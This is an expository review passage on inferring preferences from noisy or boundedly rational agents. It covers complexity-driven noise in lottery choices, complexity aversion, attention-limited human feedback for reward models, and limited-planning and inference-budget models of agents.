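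When an agent compares two equally complex tickets with the same default, a pull toward that default is hard to tell from noise. The default cancels out, leaving a difference of *w* × (value of *a* − value of *b*), so the agent chooses exactly as one with no pull and a precision of *w*β would. Offering a sure payment instead of a second ticket helps, because the payment's value is obvious and isn't pulled toward a default. Suppose an agent with a precision of 0.5 per dollar holds the 90% ticket and is offered $21. With noise alone, the agent keeps the ticket 68% of the time. If a pull also makes the ticket seem worth $20.50, the agent keeps it only 44% of the time. A pull changes the offer at which the agent keeps the ticket half the time, while noise flattens the curve that relates offers to choices.

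Average valuations are less useful here, because the person in the first section who answers at random 35% of the time has the same averages as someone with a steady pull of *w* = 0.65. To distinguish them, the learner has to ask the same person repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary.

### How much noise complexity adds

For precision to vary with difficulty, a learner needs a complexity score for each problem. Counting errors in ordinary choices requires already knowing what people want, so Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, asked a question with a right answer. They showed 1,148 people sets of lotteries and asked which lottery would pay the most on average if a computer ran it 100,000 times. A correct answer could earn $10. Across 2,220 problems, the average error rate was 27%. They then fitted a formula that predicts the error rate from features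 of the problem, and used the prediction as the complexity score for any pair of lotteries.

The best single predictor is what they call excess dissimilarity. To compute it, one lines up each lottery's outcomes from worst to best, averages the absolute differences between the two lists, and subtracts the difference in expected value. In their example, an 80% chance of $20 is easy to compare with a 70% chance of $21, and hard to compare with a 21% chance of $70. The two alternatives have the same expected value, $14.70, but the excess dissimilarity is 1.4 in the easy comparison and 21 in the hard one. The score also rises when

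- neither lottery is at least as good as the other throughout,
- the payouts are large or include losses,
- there are many possible outcomes,
- the probabilities are themselves uncertain,
- the expected values are close together.

For the score to apply to real choices, the features that make it hard to compare averages must also make it hard to compare expected utilities. This can hold even if people aren't risk-neutral. To support this assumption, Enke and Shubatt asked people how sure they were of their own choices between lotteries, and the average uncertainty about a problem had a correlation of 0.49 with its score. They also make the normative assumption that any distortion of the stated probabilities is an error. Someone who regards probability weighting as a preference would not accept that.

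They applied the score to about one million decisions on some 11,000 problems. Most of these came from a dataset by Peterson and colleagues, in which each person answered each of their problems five times. From the simplest problems to the most complex, the share of people who contradicted themselves at least once rose by 35 percentage points, and the share of choices for the lottery with the higher expected value fell by 39 percentage points. The contradictions are better evidence of error, because a person may prefer the lower expected value, but stable tastes, even unusual ones, should produce the same answer all five times unless the person is indifferent.

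Under the Boltzmann formula, people contradict themselves more often when two options are close in value. But the gap in value, estimated with a fitted version of prospect theory, explained only 3% of the variation between problems in how often people contradicted themselves, while complexity explained 30%.

Two of Enke and Shubatt's problems show the size of the effect. In one, people chose between a sure $25 and a lottery that almost always paid $18, with a 1% chance of $33. In the other, they chose between a sure $26 and a lottery that paid $8 with a 75% chance and $52 otherwise. The sure amount is better by about $7 on average in both, but 9% of choices went to the lottery in the first problem and 42% in the second. A learner that set β from the first problem and kept it constant would conclude that the gap in the second was only about $1. (Enke and Shubatt say that they picked these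 examples by hand, and some people may simply like having a shot at $52.)

#### Spurious risk aversion

Noise that grows with difficulty doesn't cancel out across problems. Lotteries whose prizes are far apart are both riskier and harder to value. Suppose a risk-neutral person chooses between such a lottery and a sure amount smaller than the lottery's expected value. The lottery is better, so noise can only make them choose it less often, and they appear to dislike risk. If the sure amount is larger than the expected value, noise makes them choose the lottery too often, and they appear to enjoy risk.

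Enke and Shubatt find this reversal in their data. They took 2,678 problems that offered a sure payment and no losses, and fitted the utility function *x* to the power α, where α = 1 means risk neutrality and a lower α means risk aversion. The estimate of α was 0.77 in the problems where the lottery had the higher expected value and 1.04 in the others. For a 50% chance of $25, the first estimate implies a value of $10.16 and the second a value of $12.84, so the same population looks clearly risk-averse or slightly risk-seeking depending on which problems the analyst includes. Most laboratory experiments use lotteries with an expected value at least as high as the sure payment. Enke and Shubatt suspect that this makes standard estimates of risk aversion over small sums too high.

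Preferences could also explain the pattern, because prospect theory predicts a similar reversal if people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to the sure payment. But prospect theory fitted these choices better when gains and losses were measured from zero than from the sure payment. The pattern also looked much the same when both options were lotteries and there was no sure payment to compare with. Both findings favor noise, but they don't rule out some real risk aversion as well, and Enke and Shubatt don't claim that they do.

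#### What happens to the fit

Enke and Shubatt accounted for complexity in a choice model by making the precision depend on a version of their score that leaves out how close the options are in value. This takes one extra parameter. The table gives the share of variation in choice rates that each model explained.

| Model of what people value | Constant precision | Precision depends on complexity |
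|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 46% | 60% |
| Prospect theory | 58% | 69% |

Adding the single complexity parameter improved the expected value model more than adding all five of prospect theory's extra parameters did. As the opening example would suggest, prospect theory with constant precision underpredicted choices of the better option in simple problems and overpredicted them in complex ones. Letting precision vary removed most of this error.

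Prospect theory still adds nine points to the fit once precision varies, so either people have some of the preferences it describes, or they make regular errors that noise does not account for. A better fit alone does not prove that the model has found the right preferences. Enke and Shubatt note that probability weighting tends to add little in choices between two options and much more when people state valuations, so these results may understate how biased valuations are.

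Even the drift towards 50:50 may partly reflect a pull towards people's prior beliefs. In a further experiment, Enke and Shubatt changed people's prior beliefs about which option was better. These beliefs influenced choices more in complex problems, although the evidence was fairly weak (significant at the 5% level with one version of the score and at 10% with another). If people rely on prior beliefs when a problem is too hard, they will choose at about 50:50 only when those beliefs favor neither option.

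### Simplicity as a taste

Enke and Shubatt saw no sign that people dislike complexity. When the alternative was a sure payment, people chose complex lotteries less often if the lottery was the better option and more often if it was the worse one. If they disliked complexity, they would have chosen complex lotteries less often whatever the alternative.

By contrast, Puri (2025), in *Simplicity and Risk*, found in experiments that the risk premium rose with complexity even when the lotteries had the same moments (average, spread and similar summary statistics). The risk premium is the amount by which a lottery's expected value exceeds what a person thinks it is worth. Random answers could produce this result only if the middle of the answer scale lay below the lotteries' expected values. Models that combine prospect theory with a penalty for each additional outcome also predict choices well,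 and Fudenberg and Puri (2022), in *Simplicity and Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, conclude that both parts are needed.

Puri's subjects also violated dominance more often as complexity rose, meaning they chose an option that was no better in any respect and worse in some. Either noise or a dislike of complexity would explain this. For example, a lottery that pays $10, $11 or $12 with equal chances pays $11 on average. Someone who subtracts $2 for its complexity values it at $9 and will accept $9.50 for it, although the lottery can't pay less than $10.

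The right action for the learner depends on what the $2 reflects. If it reflects the effort of working out the lottery's value, a learner that does this work for the person should keep the lottery. If the person dislikes owning something they don't understand, the learner should sell it, because its calculation doesn't remove that dislike. Puri found that complexity aversion varies with cognitive ability, which would be expected if effort is part of the reason, but tastes could differ with ability too.

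The wider evidence on complexity aversion is mixed. *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) cites some studies that found a liking for complexity and others that found as much liking as aversion. Georgalos and Nabil re-analyzed an experiment by Moffatt and colleagues, in which 80 people chose between lotteries with equal expected values and up to 27 outcomes. Moffatt and colleagues had classed 50% of people as averse to complexity, 33% as neutral and 17% as attracted to it. The average person was close to neutral by the end of the experiment, but a fixed taste should not fade that quickly. Georgalos and Nabil suggest that people may have found a way to decide that made the complexity matter less.

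Georgalos and Nabil compared three models that include a dislike of complexity with a "toolbox" model, in which each person switches between two to five rules of thumb. The toolbox model best described the choices of 41 of the 80 people. When they fitted the models to two thirds of the first-round choices and predicted the rest, it predicted best for 62 people. (They report 56 for predictions of a second round of choices, but the counts for the four models then add up to 84 people. A breakdown elsewhere in the paper implies 52.) The most common rules were cautious and needed no averages, such as "take the lottery with the highest minimum prize".

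A person who follows that rule can look as if they dislike complexity, or risk, when they are avoiding arithmetic. Their errors also tend to go in one direction, so a lower β would not describe them. However, Georgalos and Nabil tried 627 toolboxes for each person against only three rival models, which gave the toolboxes an advantage, although testing on new choices removes some of it. None of the rivals allowed precision to fall with complexity, so the re-analysis doesn't test the explanation that Enke and Shubatt favor. And someone who takes the highest minimum prize may do so because they care about the worst case, not because they want to avoid arithmetic.

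Theorists have also modeled a preference for simplicity. In *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, Dong and Mononen (2026) start from rules about choice and derive that an agent values a lottery at its expected utility minus a complexity penalty, which depends on the lottery's probabilities but not its prizes. Their main rule is that if two lotteries offer the same prize with the same probability, changing that prize in both should not affect which lottery the agent prefers. Under additional conditions, the penalty depends only on the number of different prizes, as in Puri's theory. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, instead measures how badly a single outcome can summarize the lottery. For monetary prizes, this can be the average distance between the prizes and their median.

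All of these measures give the 90% and 10% tickets the same complexity. The two tickets have the same list of probabilities and the same number of prizes. On Principi's measure both score $2.50, because each is $25 away from its most likely result 10% of the time. This justifies subtracting the same $2 from both in the earlier example. The measures disagree about a 50% ticket:

| Chance of winning $25 | Expected value | Pull towards $12.50 (*w* = 0.8) | $2 cost for having two prizes | 0.8 × Principi's measure as the cost |
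|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22.50 | $20.50 | $20.50 | $20.50 |
| 50% | $12.50 | $12.50 | $10.50 | $2.50 |
| 10% | $2.50 | $4.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Another test is to split a prize into two almost identical ones. Dong and Mononen point out that this barely changes what the lottery pays but does change its probabilities, and that experiments have found effects on choice. Suppose the 90% chance of $25 becomes a 45% chance of $25 and a 45% chance of $24.99. If complexity rises with the number of prizes, someone who dislikes complexity now values the ticket at less than $20.50. Someone who falls back on equal odds values it at more, because two of the three possible results are now wins. This raises the default from $12.50 to about $16.70 and the valuation to about $21.30.

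Some evidence suggests that people pay for simplicity outside the laboratory. Dong and Mononen cite work by Goodman and Puri on people who buy simple two-outcome bets even though cheaper alternatives are at least as good. But the model's penalty for complexity may not reflect a preference. The axioms describe a pattern of choices, and someone who avoids complicated bets because they struggle with them could produce the same pattern. Principi interprets complexity aversion in this model as a cognitive component of risk aversion, which leaves open whether a learner should respect it.

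### Human comparisons as training data

Developers who train language models on human comparisons face the same problem, because some pairs of answers are much harder to judge than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a person's choice between two answers as

log odds = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would find if they considered everything relevant. The multiplier β is how much attention they give this difference, which can vary between comparisons. The term η covers habits unrelated to Δ, such as favoring the answer shown first. An even split of votes can then mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way people rarely notice, for example because the other is fluent but contains a subtle mistake. A standard reward model assigns the two answers similar rewards in both cases.

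If people pay more attention to some comparisons than others, there may also be no single reward function that fits their votes. In an example adapted from Xing, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and people have no irrelevant habits. They pay close attention when comparing B with C, but little when comparing A with either.

| Comparison | True difference | β | Log odds | Votes for the better answer |
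|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

The better answer wins the majority vote in every pair. But if A beats B by 0.4 in log odds and B beats C by 2, any single set of scores must put A ahead of C by 2.4, while in the votes A leads C by only 0.4. Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the votes exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A.

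Developers will fit a reward model anyway, and its scores will be a compromise. If they ask about each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though most people preferred A to B. If they ask about A and B four times as often as about each of the other pairs, A ranks first. People's values and votes are the same in both cases, so the learned ranking depends on how often the developers ask about each pair. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would make the scores more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

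A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem, because the learner can't separate reward, attention and habit using votes alone. Xing shows that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of habits accounts for the votes perfectly. This result is closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners. Even a learner that knows how attentive people are needs more votes when they are less attentive. At low levels of attention, halving β roughly quadruples the number of votes the learner needs to find out which answer is better.

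Xing looked for loops where the log odds don't add up in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the models' answers. No single set of scores could represent 4.2% of the voting pattern. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The excess seemed to be largest for programming questions, which plausibly take the most effort to judge. The excess is real but small, and attention may not be the cause, since pooling votes from many people and questions can create such loops even if everyone pays full attention. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, because if people consistently favor a familiar format, the log odds can add up around every loop while the scores partly measure format.

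Some recent methods let β vary. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model β as a function of facts about the person giving feedback, such as age, and estimate that function together with the reward. They need part of the function to be known in advance, because otherwise reversing the signs of both the reward and β would predict exactly the same choices, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pairs. The known part is a normative assumption about whose choices to trust. The method is better suited to differences between people than between questions, because they treat the facts about the person as independent of the answers being compared.

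Horter and colleagues set β separately for each judgment. A language model estimates the probability *D* that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (θ − *D*))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and *k* controls how sharply it falls. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, for instance, a judgment with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with *D* = 0.8 gets 0.05.

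They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated feedback that favored the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the correct answer about 2% of the time, and one trained with the variable β gave it 68% of the time. The same model without this training scored 42%. The gains depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. Where its accuracy was above 85%, scores rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β, and where it was below 55%, they rose by one point at most.

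Earlier work by Singhal and colleagues set a lower β for questions estimated to be more difficult. Horter and colleagues object that this also discounts the people who got a difficult question right. Another problem is that if three quarters of the judgments on a question favor the same wrong answer, lowering β for every judgment still leaves that answer ahead. Lowering β only for the suspect judgments can put the right answer ahead.

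But if β depends on which answer the person chose, the model no longer describes how people choose, because the probabilities of the two possible choices don't add up to one. It works instead as a rule for how much to trust each judgment, and the judge's standard determines what counts as an error. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This defense is reasonable for questions with a right answer, but not for the $19 valuation, which may reflect a real dislike of risk.

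## Models of agents with limited planning

If precision falls with complexity, choices in hard problems approach 50:50. But an agent may also get a hard problem wrong in the same way every time. A learner can predict such errors by simulating a procedure the agent might use to decide, stopping it early, and treating the unfinished answer as the agent's choice. Harder problems then lead to more errors because the procedure is further from finished when it stops, so the learner needs no separate complexity score.

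### Temptation and unfinished plans

Early work modeled particular human failings. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. Its agents discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Such agents change their minds as a reward gets close, so they may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

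In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 1 and that on arrival the donuts are worth 10 and the café 24. From her starting point, the nearest branch is two steps away, the branch on her route is three and the café is five. At the start, the café is worth 24/6 = 4 to Alice and the nearest donuts about 10/3 = 3.3, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the second branch, the donuts are worth the full 10 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 24/3 = 8, so she goes in.

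A learner with an accurate model of how Alice plans can infer that the café is worth between two and three times as much to her as the donuts. If the café were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. A learner that models every error as noise will probably infer that she prefers donuts.

Evans and colleagues infer an agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise together. In one example, the agent ate donuts on two outings and went to the café on one, by a roundabout route that avoided the donut shop. Their model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought so too. The judges were the only standard of correctness, so the result shows that the model resembles human judgment but not whether that judgment is right. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard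 as a priority.

Errors can make an agent's reward easier to infer if the learner knows how the agent errs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers with four possible reward functions that differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who went off the road to overtake. A learner that knew these drivers planned three steps ahead gained about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the reward. In other simulations, a learner that wrongly treated biased agents as merely noisy could end up with worse beliefs about the reward than it started with.

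Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled the planning itself as limited. Their agents plan a little, act, and then plan again:

1. The agent has a goal from a list of possible goals.
2. If its current plan doesn't cover the present situation, the agent draws a random search budget, which is the largest number of situations it may examine.
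3. It searches for a way to the goal, and tends to explore situations where the cost so far plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance is low. When the budget runs out, it keeps a partial plan that leads to the last situation it selected.
4. It takes the next action in the plan, and the situation changes.
5. The observer sees the new situation, perhaps with some error, and the process returns to step 2.

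To infer the goal while the agent is still acting, the observer keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every new observation, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that fit what happened. It can occasionally replace poor guesses with copies or variations of good ones. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that include it. Because the agent only plans a short way ahead, the observer never has to solve the full problem for every goal. In a game with doors, keys and gems, this method averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for an IRL method that assumed Boltzmann choices and still failed to converge.

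The observer can also infer a goal that the agent never reaches. In one maze, an agent spends its first key on a door near the blue gem without having collected the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. The observer still concludes that the agent wanted the blue gem. Eight people judged ten episodes in this game, and their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning model, against 0.51 for a Boltzmann model that had access to the whole episode in advance. The Boltzmann model treats undoing an earlier move as fairly likely noise, so it infers too little when an agent turns back for a forgotten key. The comparison with human judgments was a small pilot study, and in all the experiments the observer chose from a list of at most 20 goals.

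### Latent inference budgets

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) sets out a general way to learn a reward and a planning limit together. The "inference budget" is how long the agent's decision procedure runs, and it is "latent" because the learner never observes it.

The paper's opening example is an agent in a maze that can contain a blue star and an orange star. The agent goes to the blue star when only that one is available, and to the orange star when both are. In another version of the maze, the orange star is harder to find, although the best path to it is no longer than before, and the agent goes to the blue star. The natural explanation is that the agent still prefers the orange star but didn't find a path to it.

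A Boltzmann model cannot represent this explanation. Its choice probabilities depend only on β and the true values of the options. These are the same in both mazes, so the agent chooses the orange star with the same probability *p* in each. The probability of seeing orange in the easy maze and blue in the hard one is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4 for any reward function. The probability of seeing this pattern ten times in a row is below one in a million.

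Letting precision fall with complexity only partly solves the problem. If the orange star is worth more, the agent still chooses it at least half the time in the hard maze, so the probability of ten blue choices out of ten is at most about one in a thousand. A limited search can explain all ten, because an agent that never finds the orange star will always take the blue one.

Jacob and colleagues calculate the probability of an action by averaging over the possible budgets *b*:

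P(action) = Σ P(*b*) × P(action given the reward and *b*),

where Σ means adding up over all values of *b*. Suppose an agent finds the orange star after examining 10 positions in the easy maze and 40 in the hard one, and takes the best star it has found. Its budget is 5 positions with probability 0.2, 20 with probability 0.5, and 60 with probability 0.3. It then reaches the orange star 80% of the time in the easy maze and 30% of the time in the hard one. A learner that saw these percentages could work backwards to find that 80% of the agent's budgets are at least 10 and 30% are at least 40.

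To fit the model to a dataset, the learner finds the reward and the budget probabilities that maximize the sum of the logarithms of this probability over all observed actions. The agents can belong to several groups, such as strong and weak players. All groups share one reward function, but each has its own distribution of budgets. The learner therefore attributes every difference between the groups to their budgets, so if the groups actually want different things, the inferred budgets will be wrong.

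#### Why the sum is affordable

Jacob and colleagues evaluate the formula with a single run of the agent's procedure, rather than a separate run for every possible budget. They use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer, and they require each intermediate state to follow from the previous one in a fixed amount of time. A run of 100 steps therefore also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets. Separate runs for budgets of 1 to 100 steps would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps for each observed action.

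Many familiar search procedures build on their earlier work. A maze search that has looked four moves ahead only needs to add the positions one move further on to look five moves ahead. Monte Carlo tree search, which chess programs use to explore promising lines of play, adds to the same tree at every step.

#### Results in mazes, language and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the agent's next move or, in the language task, the color a speaker meant.

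| Task | Source of the data | Budget model | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Language, players grouped by skill | People | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Language, rounds grouped by difficulty | People | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | People | 44.17% | 43.77% |

Jacob and colleagues generated the maze data from the budget model itself, using agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, so the large gain there shows only that the fitting method works when its assumptions are true. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline, because a random guess among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. Still, the budget model recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of precision barely differed between agents that looked 1 move ahead and those that looked 20. Jacob and colleagues suggest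 that the remaining prediction errors came from errors in the inferred rewards, which would mean that the model inferred the agents' budgets more accurately than their rewards.

In the language task, a speaker describes one of three colors so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple" even if another patch is purple too, while one who thinks about the listener may call it "blue". The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning. Including it in the model made almost no difference to accuracy, since a model without any such reasoning scored 83.3%. According to the inferred budgets, speakers in the least successful pairs spoke only literally, while those in better pairs sometimes took the listener into account, but only in the hardest rounds.

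In chess, the budget model only slightly beat the rival model, which estimated how much players rely on search rather than first impressions. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. Players with more time can search for longer, so the link with time is good evidence that the budgets reflect real differences in planning. But chess does not test whether the model can infer preferences, because all the players want to win. Jacob and colleagues also learned the value of positions from about 6 million moves before they fitted any budgets. The mazes were therefore the only task where the model had to infer an unknown reward function and the budgets together.

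Agents can have limits other than search time. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which objects a person pays attention to, since someone who doesn't notice a car will plan as if it weren't there. They applied the method to artificial drivers in real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset.

### Foresight that varies by situation

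People don't always look equally far ahead, even within one task. In their road-crossing and highway study, Kim and colleagues account for this by learning a single reward function and several policies with different horizons. Each policy adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. The horizons range from 2 to 10 steps in the road-crossing task and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. After the reward function and policies are fixed, a separate component, the router, learns how much weight to give each horizon in each situation.

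The table shows how often each method predicted the participants' actions in episodes that it had not trained on.

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of horizons, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of horizons, varying by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

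Letting foresight vary within an episode added 3 to 4 percentage points over a fixed mix, a fair comparison because both versions use the same policies. However, direct imitation, which infers no reward, predicted participants best in both tasks.

The inferred reward hardly changed. Its correlation with the standard method's reward was about 0.75 in the road-crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, which is close to the agreement between two training runs of the same method. It is reassuring that the inferred reward does not seem to depend much on what the learner assumes about foresight, but nobody knows the participants' true reward, so both methods could share the same mistake. The router cannot have improved the reward, because the reward was final before the router was trained.

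The inferred reward differs from participants' behavior in a sensible way. In the road-crossing task, it was higher for walking forward than for standing still in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, although participants stood still more often in six of them. Someone who wants to cross may still wait because of what could happen next, and the planner accounts for some of that waiting.

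Inferred foresight is less reliable as a measure of individual people. On the highway, estimates of how much each person's horizon changed near another car agreed poorly between training runs, with a reproducibility of only 0.17 to 0.28. Those changes also had opposite relationships with impulsivity in the two tasks. Kim and colleagues interpret this as impulsive people reacting more strongly to nearby cars, in whichever direction most participants react. They suggest testing the measure by deliberately changing people's foresight, for example with time pressure.

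### Tasks that reveal planning limits

A learner can't measure foresight in a task where looking further ahead makes no difference to behavior. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, therefore choose tasks by their expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty before the data − average uncertainty after the data.

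They estimate this for a task by simulating agents with different limits, inferring the limits from the simulated behavior, and checking how much uncertainty remains. Their tasks are trees of hidden rewards. The agent gives up 1 point to uncover each reward, then chooses a path from the root to the end of a branch. It may plan one, two or three steps ahead.

With three equally likely horizons, the learner starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The shallowest trees, with a depth of two, removed essentially none, because agents with different horizons behaved alike. Trees with a depth of three removed 0.37 bits on average, and the learner identified the right horizon in 60% of cases. At a depth of six, these figures rose to 0.75 bits and 72%. Deeper trees take more effort from participants, however, and trees with a depth of three or four gave more information per click. When the agents' memory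 was also unknown, a depth of five was the most informative overall. The best task therefore depends on what the learner has to infer and how much of the participants' time is available.

These results come from simulated agents whose planner the learner knew exactly. The learner also knew the rewards, because the experimenter puts them in the tree. Such trees are therefore similar to tasks with known answers. A learner could use them to measure a person's horizon, then use that horizon to interpret the person's choices where the reward is unknown. But this works only if the horizon carries over from one task to the other, and Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that how people reason about strategy depends heavily on the task.

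When the reward is also unknown, an observer can look for pairs of problems like the two mazes with the orange star, where the difficulty of the search changes but the value of each option stays the same. If the agent behaves differently across such a pair, that suggests its planning budget is affecting its choices.

### Agents that are still learning

An agent may also make mistakes because it doesn't yet know what it likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries various movie genres before settling on thrillers. An observer that assumes only that this person's average regret approaches zero over time can learn just their favorite genre, because always watching thrillers causes no regret whether the person much prefers them or likes every genre equally.

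To find the favorite, the observer can guess that it is the person's latest choice. The observer's total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds the person's total regret by at most a small constant.

The observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β, using estimates of their own tastes that gradually become accurate. It then counts how often they choose each genre and works out which rewards would produce those frequencies. For example, suppose β is 1 and the person eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. The true difference in reward between thrillers and documentaries is ln(60/10) = 1.79. If their first 100 choices are spread evenly over the three genres, the observer gets the following estimates:

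| Choices after the first 100 | Estimated difference (true value 1.79) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.76 |

The early exploration matters less as the record grows. If the person's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that square root. The guarantee weakens if the person rarely chooses some options, because the observer then has little evidence about them. A comparable guarantee for predicting the person's eventual choice probabilities has been conjectured but not proven.

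Both methods depend on the agent's errors fading with experience. If an agent's search always stops too early, its errors don't fade, so a longer record doesn't help. The Boltzmann version also requires the agent's value estimates to eventually become exact. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* leaves the study of agents with lasting limits to future work.

### Fitting a limited-planning model

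To fit a limited-planning model, the learner can proceed as follows:

1. Choose what the reward may depend on, and fix whatever choices cannot determine, such as its unit.
2. Choose a procedure that the agent might plausibly use and that gives an answer whenever it stops.
3. Decide which choices share a reward function and which share a distribution of budgets.
4. For each observed choice, run the procedure once up to the largest budget, and record how likely the choice is at every budget along the way.
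5. Average these probabilities over the budgets, add up their logarithms, and adjust the reward and the budget probabilities until the total stops rising. Repeat this from several starting points.
6. Generate artificial choices from the fitted model and fit the model to those. If this doesn't recover the right reward and budgets, the real data probably can't determine them either.
7. Compare the model's predictions for new choices with those of a Boltzmann model, a model with one fixed budget, and direct imitation.

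The ticket with a 90% chance of $25 shows how this could work for lotteries. Suppose a person who cares only about dollars starts from half the prize, $12.50, and moves halfway to the expected value with each step of thought. They value the ticket at $17.50 after one step, $20 after two and $21.25 after three. If they take one step 40% of the time and two steps 60% of the time, they value it at 0.4 × $17.50 + 0.6 × $20 = $19 on average. For a 10% chance of $25, the same mix of one and two steps gives an average of $6. This is the pull towards a default from the previous section, but here its strength depends on how long the person thinks.

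The choice of planning procedure in step 2 is the main normative assumption. If the learner could choose any planning procedure, it could fit any reward function to the agent's behavior, so the inferred reward is only as credible as the reasons for choosing this procedure.

#### Better predictions but no better reward

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model can correctly predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value. The learner should therefore check whether a more realistic planner changes the inferred reward as well as the predictions. If the reward changes, the learner should test the old and new rewards in a situation where they imply different actions. With real people, even this test requires independent evidence of what they want. Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because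 an experimenter who asks people about their rewards has to make assumptions about how they answer.

#### A dislike of effort that looks like a small budget

The agent in the hard maze might know the way to the orange star but dislike the route, perhaps because it has more turns. A budget model whose reward function ignores turns will attribute the agent's choice of the blue star to a short search. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an assistant who knows the agent's budget could offer a hint at the start, such as "move right". The hint can also help test which explanation is right. If the agent then goes to the orange star, it probably hadn't found the way, and if it still goes to the blue one, it probably dislikes the route.

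A person may also dislike thinking itself. They could search for longer but would rather not, so they would welcome the hint but not advice to think harder. Models of rational inattention represent this as a penalty for acquiring information, which the agent weighs against the reward it expects. Rawat and Rust describe work by Hoiles and colleagues that estimates this penalty together with the reward. The estimate shows how strongly the agent acts as if thinking were penalized, but not whether avoiding thought is one of its preferences.

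#### The wrong search procedure

Suppose the person with the tickets starts from $0 and moves halfway to the expected value with each step of thinking. After three steps, they value the 90% ticket at $19.69 and the 10% ticket at $2.19. A learner that assumes they start from $12.50 can explain the first valuation as unfinished thinking, but not the second, because unfinished thinking from $12.50 would leave the value above $2.50. The learner will infer that the person dislikes risk, although they care only about dollars.

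A similar mistake can occur when the learner is wrong about which options the agent has seen. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts, and a robot wrongly assumes they also saw a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. The robot may then infer that the shopper cares about packaging more than price or quantity. In the most extreme cases, this mistake leads the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

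The effect of assuming the wrong planning procedure varies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their observer on agents that estimated the remaining distance to the goal differently than it assumed. In a task with five possible goals, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents used a cruder estimate. In the keys and gems game, it rose from 73% to 90% when they used a better one, because their behavior became easier to interpret. With real people, whose planning procedure is unknown, the observer was right 79% of the time in the keys and gems game and 73% in the five-goal task.

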